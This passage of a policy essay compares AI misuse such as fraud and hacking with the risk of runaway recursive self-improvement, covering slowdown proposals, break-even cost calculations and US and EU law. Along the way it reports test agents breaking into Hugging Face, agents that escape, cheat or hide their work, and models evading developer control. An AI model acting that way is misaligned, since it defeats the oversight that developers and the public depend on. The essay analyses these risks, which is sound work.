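| Impact (scale of 1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the six differences supports the distraction claim. It narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses, and it disappeared in the larger Study 3. The published figures for Study 3 imply a 95% range of about −0.2 to +0.4 for the effect on impact, so a small distraction effect remains possible, but a fall of 0.42 is unlikely.

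The headlines about existential catastrophe raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Participants still worried more about immediate harms. They considered AI more capable of causing these harms and more likely to do so, but rated the impact of both kinds of risk about equally.

The result is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI, but it is much less informative about institutions. Participants rated each danger separately and could rate them all highly, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time for hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise, regulators' attention and the public agenda. It contrasts them with work by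 Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made documented harms less visible.

Five headlines are also little exposure compared with what people saw in the autumn of 2026. Coxon's resignation posts alone drew millions of views within a day, according to NDTV's *AI Swarm Could Take Over Internet In 6 To 12 Months*. The immediate harms in the experiments were mainly bias, misinformation and job losses. People might react differently to phone-hacking or investment fraud, which are crimes with a culprit and existed long before AI.

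Researchers could test the institutional claim by counting articles, hearings and grants on AI fraud and spyware before and after that September. But Anthropic's misuse report came out in the same week as the warnings, so a rise in coverage of misuse could be due to the report, and the rise might have been larger without the news about a takeover.

### Who gains from the warnings

Critics see warnings of catastrophe as a sales pitch, because they imply that the product is powerful. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a share offering when Amodei called for a slowdown, and that Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its work. Quartz read Amodei's January essay partly as a positioning statement. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture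 (shaping rules to suit itself). Infobae relays Gizmodo's point that some safety organisations also have an interest in urgency, because it helps them raise funds, though Gizmodo considered it cynical to stop at that explanation.

Coxon denied that the fear was a marketing stunt and said that executives express more of it in private than in the press. His resignation is evidence of his sincerity, but not of the forecast's accuracy. Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration, which also fits poorly with the theory that the company exaggerates to impress people. However, it gave investors a more dramatic account that autumn.

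Warnings about misuse attract the same suspicion. After Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Chinese spies had used Claude to do 80 to 90% of their work, some researchers called the report marketing, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group didn't believe that attackers could get Claude to comply so readily when it frustrated everyone else. In PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*, Bob Rudis of GreyNoise Intelligence accepted that AI made a tiny fraction of attackers faster but didn't think it meaningfully changed the threat. Tentler's doubt now looks weak, since several companies have documented attacks of this kind in 2026. Rudis's objection has held up better, because Anthropic itself says that none of its hacking cases depended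 on a technique new to defenders.

Security companies profit from fear of crime, and AI companies may profit from awe at their models. Arntz's sober article about extinction ends with an advertisement for a Malwarebytes service that removes personal data from the internet. A commercial motive is a reason to ask for the underlying records, as Tentler did with the logs of the espionage campaign, but it can't show whether a warning is false. Nearly everyone in this debate who has access to such records has a commercial motive.

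## Weighing the two threats

People who agree on all the evidence can still disagree about which threat to tackle first. The answer also depends on how much a given effort could reduce each risk.

### Why self-improvement might come first

Some harm from present-day misuse can be repaired, as when a bank refunds a defrauded customer or a company rebuilds its hacked servers. If people permanently lost control of AI, they could not try again, and they would also lose whatever they might have done with their future. The possible loss is therefore enormous, but its size is not evidence of how likely it is.

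Misuse can also be irreversible, since nobody can recall an engineered virus that is already spreading. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture, deliver and inject every dose of vaccine.

The second consideration is time. Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking, and that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to build. Governments would therefore have to prepare before they had proof, then activate the preparations as evidence came in. The proposals include emergency plans, war games, ways to verify an international agreement, and procedures for pausing particular research in a data centre. Most of these cost fairly little until someone uses them, so the expense would be tolerable even if no explosion came.

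The best objection to acting before proof is that such a policy has no obvious limit, since a lack of evidence can never count against it. Emergency powers are also open to abuse. Chan and colleagues themselves warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow research everywhere except at a company it favours.

Amodei suggests that slowing AI down is worthwhile only once safety researchers can use the extra time, which is a stricter condition than the possibility of disaster. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Safety researchers would have had little to study, and he compares studying those models to learning human psychology from bacteria.

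### How much time a slowdown could buy

In his September essay, Amodei argues that AI has now met this condition. Today's models show many of the faults that researchers need to understand, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, companies would spend the time on alignment, testing, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and running their operations more carefully.

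In January Amodei had called the idea of substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on. He says he changed his mind because of the acceleration of AI research since the summer and the Hugging Face break-in.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators lasting access to their offices and systems, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and speed limits, and governments would seek an agreement that includes China. The second step might need a waiver from American antitrust law, since competitors would be coordinating. Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026) reports that, under the plan, American companies should slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. Amodei therefore also wants to keep advanced chips from China and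 stop chip smuggling and unauthorised copying of American models.

That limit is hard to reconcile with an extra year or two. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so their lag roughly measures the American lead. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate of four months, and Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put it at about three months in December. Suppose American companies work at half speed while Chinese companies keep their pace. A four-month lead then lasts eight months, during which the Americans make four months' worth of progress, so they gain four months. Slowing down more or less changes how soon the lead runs out, but not the size of the gain.

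The true lead may be longer, because American companies have stronger models that they haven't released. Chinese companies that learn by copying American models might also slow down when the Americans do. Extending a lead of a few months to two years would still be hard, so the plan depends heavily on effective export controls or China's agreement.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government was keen on the plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins" and a charge in China's state-run *Global Times* that the plan would preserve American hegemony. The White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November sequel. A hotline could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, though it wouldn't slow AI development.

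Critics also doubt the step Anthropic took by itself. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's moral concerns conflict with his self-interest, and notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay his company's share offering. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish the banks. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that evaluators have turned out to have less access than employees, since the companies have trade secrets to protect. METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic supports that complaint. These are good objections to the plan, but they don't weaken the argument about the danger, and there is more reason to worry if companies can't restrain themselves.

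### Why misuse might come first

Misuse of AI already has victims, and the results of a campaign against fraud can be measured within a year or two. It may never be clear whether work on preventing a loss of control over AI was effective.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), by two Princeton computer scientists, makes the best-known argument for worrying less about self-improvement. It calls AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, because such technologies transform society gradually, as people and institutions learn to use them. In a conversation reported by O'Reilly, Narayanan expected recursive self-improvement to follow this pattern too. He is a little more cautious in a later keynote, published by AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). There he says that the framework holds unless something like self-improvement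 breaks the pattern, though he isn't "losing sleep over it".

Narayanan thinks people confuse four different things: self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. None of them guarantees any of the others. A company could claim self-improvement because its system tried many small changes to a model's design and kept those that worked, which software has done for years. Even a much better system would face limits outside the laboratory. Testing a new medicine can take 10 to 15 years, and reorganising factories around electric power took about 40. AI also remains unreliable. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen sharply, but reliability had risen by only five to ten percentage points.

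On this account, most of the danger comes with deployment, which people can control. Narayanan thinks a world in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be dystopian even if those systems were perfectly aligned. He thinks society should refuse to deploy AI in this way instead of relying on alignment to make it safe.

Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that a laboratory breakthrough would transform the economy overnight. Chan and colleagues partly agree, since they accept that experiments, supply chains and regulation could hold back even superhuman AI. But slow adoption offers much less protection against attacks. A hospital can't use an agent that fails one time in ten, whereas a criminal can use one that fails nine times in ten if each attempt costs a few cents. Attacks can also happen before an agent is deployed, as when agents that OpenAI was still testing broke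 into Hugging Face.

*AI as Normal Technology* has drawn several long replies, including Scott Alexander's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it isn't evidence that the original essay is wrong.

Narayanan's keynote gives reasons to worry less about self-improvement, but it doesn't argue that misuse is the greater danger. Security specialists come closer to that view. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that efforts to keep advanced models from attackers may divert money and political attention from repairing the weak systems that make attacks so damaging. Repairing those systems would also help against attackers who use no AI, and against a runaway agent.

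However, people have known about many of these repairs for years without making them. Idaho National Laboratory, an American government research centre, explains that energy, water, transport, healthcare and finance companies save money by connecting all their systems, whereas security costs money and nobody can put a value on resilience until it is needed. Someone therefore has to pay for the repairs or make them compulsory, and more public attention to misuse might not lead to either.

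### A break-even calculation

The usual objection to putting self-improvement first is that a vast enough loss can justify anything, however improbable it is. A calculation shows when this objection is fair. Suppose a government can fund one of two programmes that cost the same, one against misuse and one against a catastrophe caused by self-improving AI. They do equal good when:

a × M = b × p × V

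M is the harm that misuse would otherwise do over ten years, and a is the share of it that the first programme prevents. V is the loss in a catastrophe, p is its probability over the same ten years, and b is the share of that probability that the second programme removes. Rearranging gives the break-even probability:

p = (a × M) ÷ (b × V)

Suppose M is $100 billion, or $10 billion a year, and the misuse programme prevents a tenth of it, saving $10 billion. The table compares this with two catastrophes. The first is a takeover of the internet that costs $500 billion, in line with Amodei's "hundreds of billions". The second is human extinction, valued at $8 quadrillion, or $1 million for each of eight billion people. All these values are illustrative.

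| Share of the catastrophe's probability removed (b) | Break-even probability, internet takeover | Break-even probability, extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.00125% |
| 1% | none | 0.0125% |
| 0.1% | none | 0.125% |
| 0.01% | none | 1.25% |
| 0.001% | none | 12.5% |

The programme against self-improvement does more good than the misuse programme if the probability of the catastrophe is higher than the figure in the table. "None" means that the misuse programme does more good even if the catastrophe is certain.

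If self-improving AI threatens a disaster that people could recover from, misuse usually takes priority. If it threatens extinction, the priority depends on b, the share of the risk that the programme would remove. Two people who both put the risk at 5% should set different priorities if one thinks the programme would remove 0.01% of it and the other thinks 0.001%. Public arguments are mostly about p, the probability of extinction, but b matters just as much, and nobody has measured it.

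Safety work might even increase the risk. Amodei founded Anthropic to make AI safer, but he concedes that a leading AI company also accelerates the field. Suppose a programme has a 55% chance of cutting the risk by 0.01% and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount. On average it cuts the risk by only 0.001%, so the break-even probability rises from 1.25% to 12.5%.

The break-even figures also depend on the assumptions about misuse. If the misuse programme prevented a fifth of the harm instead of a tenth, every figure would double. Including an unlikely catastrophe could raise them further. A 1% chance that someone uses AI to cause a pandemic with 100 million deaths would add $1 trillion to the expected harm, ten times as much as everything else in M. If the programme also prevented a tenth of that harm, the break-even figure of 1.25% would rise to 13.75%. A programme that included defences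 against engineered diseases might have this effect, though a campaign against dating scams would not.

The objection about small probabilities is partly right. Someone who also counts a thousand future generations of the same size can multiply V by a thousand, which lowers the 1.25% to 0.00125%. The answer then depends on a probability too small for anyone to estimate, and the same method could justify spending on almost any imagined disaster. But many of the people who fear self-improving AI put the risk at several per cent or more, which is not small; few people would board an aircraft with a 5% chance of crashing. A better reply to them is to dispute the estimate or ask what the proposed programme would achieve.

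Governments can fund work on both threats. The first few million dollars spent on a threat usually do more good than the next few million, because they pay for the easiest improvements. So even a government that is sure which threat is worse could do more good by spending some of its money on the other.

### How each threat makes the other worse

Faster AI research would also give attackers better tools, but the calculation treats the two threats as separate. Chan and colleagues list biological attacks and cyberattacks among the dangers that an intelligence explosion would bring sooner.

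Open-weight models are one way new abilities reach attackers, but they lag behind commercial models. General estimates put the lag at three or four months, while Epoch AI (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer one for hacking. Attackers who can't get past the safeguards on a commercial model may have to wait about six or seven months for an open-weight model with the same hacking abilities.

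How much faster research helps these attackers depends on whether the makers of open-weight models can keep up. Take a hacking ability that the leading companies would reach in 12 months at the old pace. With a lag of six months, it appears in an open-weight model in month 18. Now suppose the leading companies double their pace and reach it in month 6:

| Makers of open-weight models | Attackers can download the ability in | Time for defenders to prepare |
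|---|---|---|
| Stay six months behind | Month 12 | 6 months |
| Keep their old pace | Month 18 | 12 months |

In the first case, attackers get the ability six months earlier than they otherwise would. In the second, they get it no earlier, and defenders with access to the leading models gain another six months. Self-improvement inside a few closed companies could therefore help either side, depending on how fast its results leak out through published research, distillation or theft.

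Theft would eliminate the delay. According to Nguyen's *Scaling Intelligence*, Anthropic revealed in April 2026 that its Mythos model had found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, and that it would not release the model generally. Soon afterwards, the security newsletter Resilient Cyber relayed a Bloomberg report that an unauthorised group had gained access to Mythos through a contractor. Such access is less serious than theft of the model's files, because a company can shut off access but can't recall a copy. A thief with the files could remove the safeguards and run the model unobserved. A state with enough chips could also use the model for AI research, giving it its own self-improvement loop with no outside oversight.

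Misuse can in turn make self-improvement more dangerous. Distillation by foreign companies narrows the American lead, which reduces the time Amodei's plan could gain and strengthens the argument for racing ahead.

*The Dual Use Gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even if AI helps attackers and defenders equally, anyone without the defensive tools is worse off. Suppose attackers need ten days to write an attack after a software flaw becomes public, and a bank and a hospital each take seven to install the fix, so both are safe. If AI makes attackers and the bank ten times faster, the attack takes one day and the bank needs less than one. The hospital still takes seven days, so it is exposed for six.

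### Shared measures

Because the threats are linked, some measures reduce both:

| Measure | Use against runaway self-improvement | Use against misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model files | Makes it harder for a model to copy itself out, or for a rival to start its own loop | Stops attackers from running a model without its safeguards |
| Reporting incidents | Reveals agents that escape, cheat or hide their work | Warns others about an attacker's methods |
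| Outside evaluation | Checks whether people can still oversee automated research | Checks whether safeguards block harmful requests |

Protecting model files may deserve the highest priority, since it guards against spies, criminals and the model itself. Chan and colleagues suggest running certain tests of AI research systems on networks with no outside connection, to keep the files in and to contain agents that try to get out. Such isolation would also have prevented several of the break-ins during testing.

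Incident reports take little effort by comparison, but they depend on companies noticing incidents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were slow to discover break-ins by their own agents.

Outside evaluators need different skills for the two threats. Someone who is good at tricking a model into writing malware may not be able to tell whether a company's research is speeding up. But a single evaluation team could use the same access, legal agreements and much of the same technical equipment for both threats, and these are expensive to set up twice.

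### Measures that conflict

The sharpest conflict so far came in June 2026. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June. Defenders who relied on the models had to do without them for 19 days, until they returned on 1 July.

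The security training organisation SANS concluded that the order had hurt defenders more than attackers. Skilled attackers had already combined several weaker models into capable systems, and they ignore export controls. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who had read the research behind the order, said the model was finding, fixing and testing flaws, as defenders do every day. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe called the outcome disastrous and blamed a policy debate dominated by people who have never defended a network.

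Their experience deserves weight, but the argument goes too far if it means that limits on access don't hinder attackers. In Anthropic's misuse cases, several attackers fell back on weaker models because filters on the better ones blocked them. The benefit to defenders was hard to confirm at first. Resilient Cyber reported in the spring that the security company VulnCheck could directly link only one publicly catalogued flaw to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using Mythos defensively. The catalogue may have been behind, since companies often keep a flaw secret until they have fixed it.

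Slowing development creates a similar problem over a longer period. Defenders would wait longer for better tools while the makers of open-weight models caught up. If open-weight models were six months behind in hacking ability and the leading companies slowed to half speed, defenders would lose their whole advantage within a year unless those makers slowed down too.

Companies could avoid part of this conflict by slowing only some kinds of work. For example, they could limit how much AI research they hand over to their models without delaying a tool that finds flaws in hospital software. Amodei's proposals leave room for this, since he wants to continue training models and regards AI as one of the best defences against careless or malicious uses of AI. The two kinds of work can't be fully separated, because a model that is better at repairing code is usually also better at writing the code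 for its successor.

The measures also differ on openness. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* describes security as a race to detect a flaw, verify it, coordinate a response and distribute the fix. If only one company can see the code, it has to do all of this alone, whereas an open project can share the work. Hugging Face makes money from open models, but the point is sound, and open models also help organisations that can't afford the best commercial ones. Chan and colleagues add that the spread of AI abilities could help stop any one company or state from becoming too powerful. However, nobody can monitor or withdraw an open-weight model. A government that fears a concentration of power might therefore encourage open models, while one that fears engineered diseases might restrict them.

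### What the law covers

Existing law covers the people who misuse AI much better than it covers the companies that build it. Fraud, extortion and unauthorised hacking are crimes whatever tools the criminal uses, but it is hard to catch criminals abroad or to hold a government to account for its own surveillance. The newer AI laws apply to developers and mostly address catastrophes.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027 to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million, less than 0.2% of any covered company's annual revenue.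 A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. According to Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it will be the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

SB 53 addresses both threats, but only in their most extreme forms. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks by AI without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control. A single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Ordinary fraud falls far below that threshold, since all the AI-related losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025 totaled less than $1 billion.

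The law may also miss some of the most capable models. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below that threshold, according to Kaplan's figures. As training becomes more efficient, a threshold based on computing power covers less of the risk that worried legislators.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists loss of control and AI-assisted hacking among the risks that companies should assess. Companies can choose to follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, whose duties are binding.

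Self-improvement would begin inside a company, with models that the public can't use. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules, including those in California, New York and Europe, either don't adequately cover this internal research or don't specify which indicators companies must report. A company could meet its duty to publish a framework without disclosing how much of its research is done by AI or how fast its models are improving. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for California's SB 53 separate from its own safety policy, and doubts that risk reports can bind a company that wants to game them.

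The White House accord of September 2026 covers some of this ground but creates no legal duties. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control: safeguards during training and use, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. But the accord names no common auditor or standard method of testing, so two companies could pass very different tests.

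Amodei's November proposals would make much of this compulsory under federal law. They include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on the pace of frontier development, and separate speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. States could still pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies that followed the rules would still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness. The speed limits would be the largest addition, because the state laws described here, the European code and the accord do not limit how quickly a company may hand its research over to AI.
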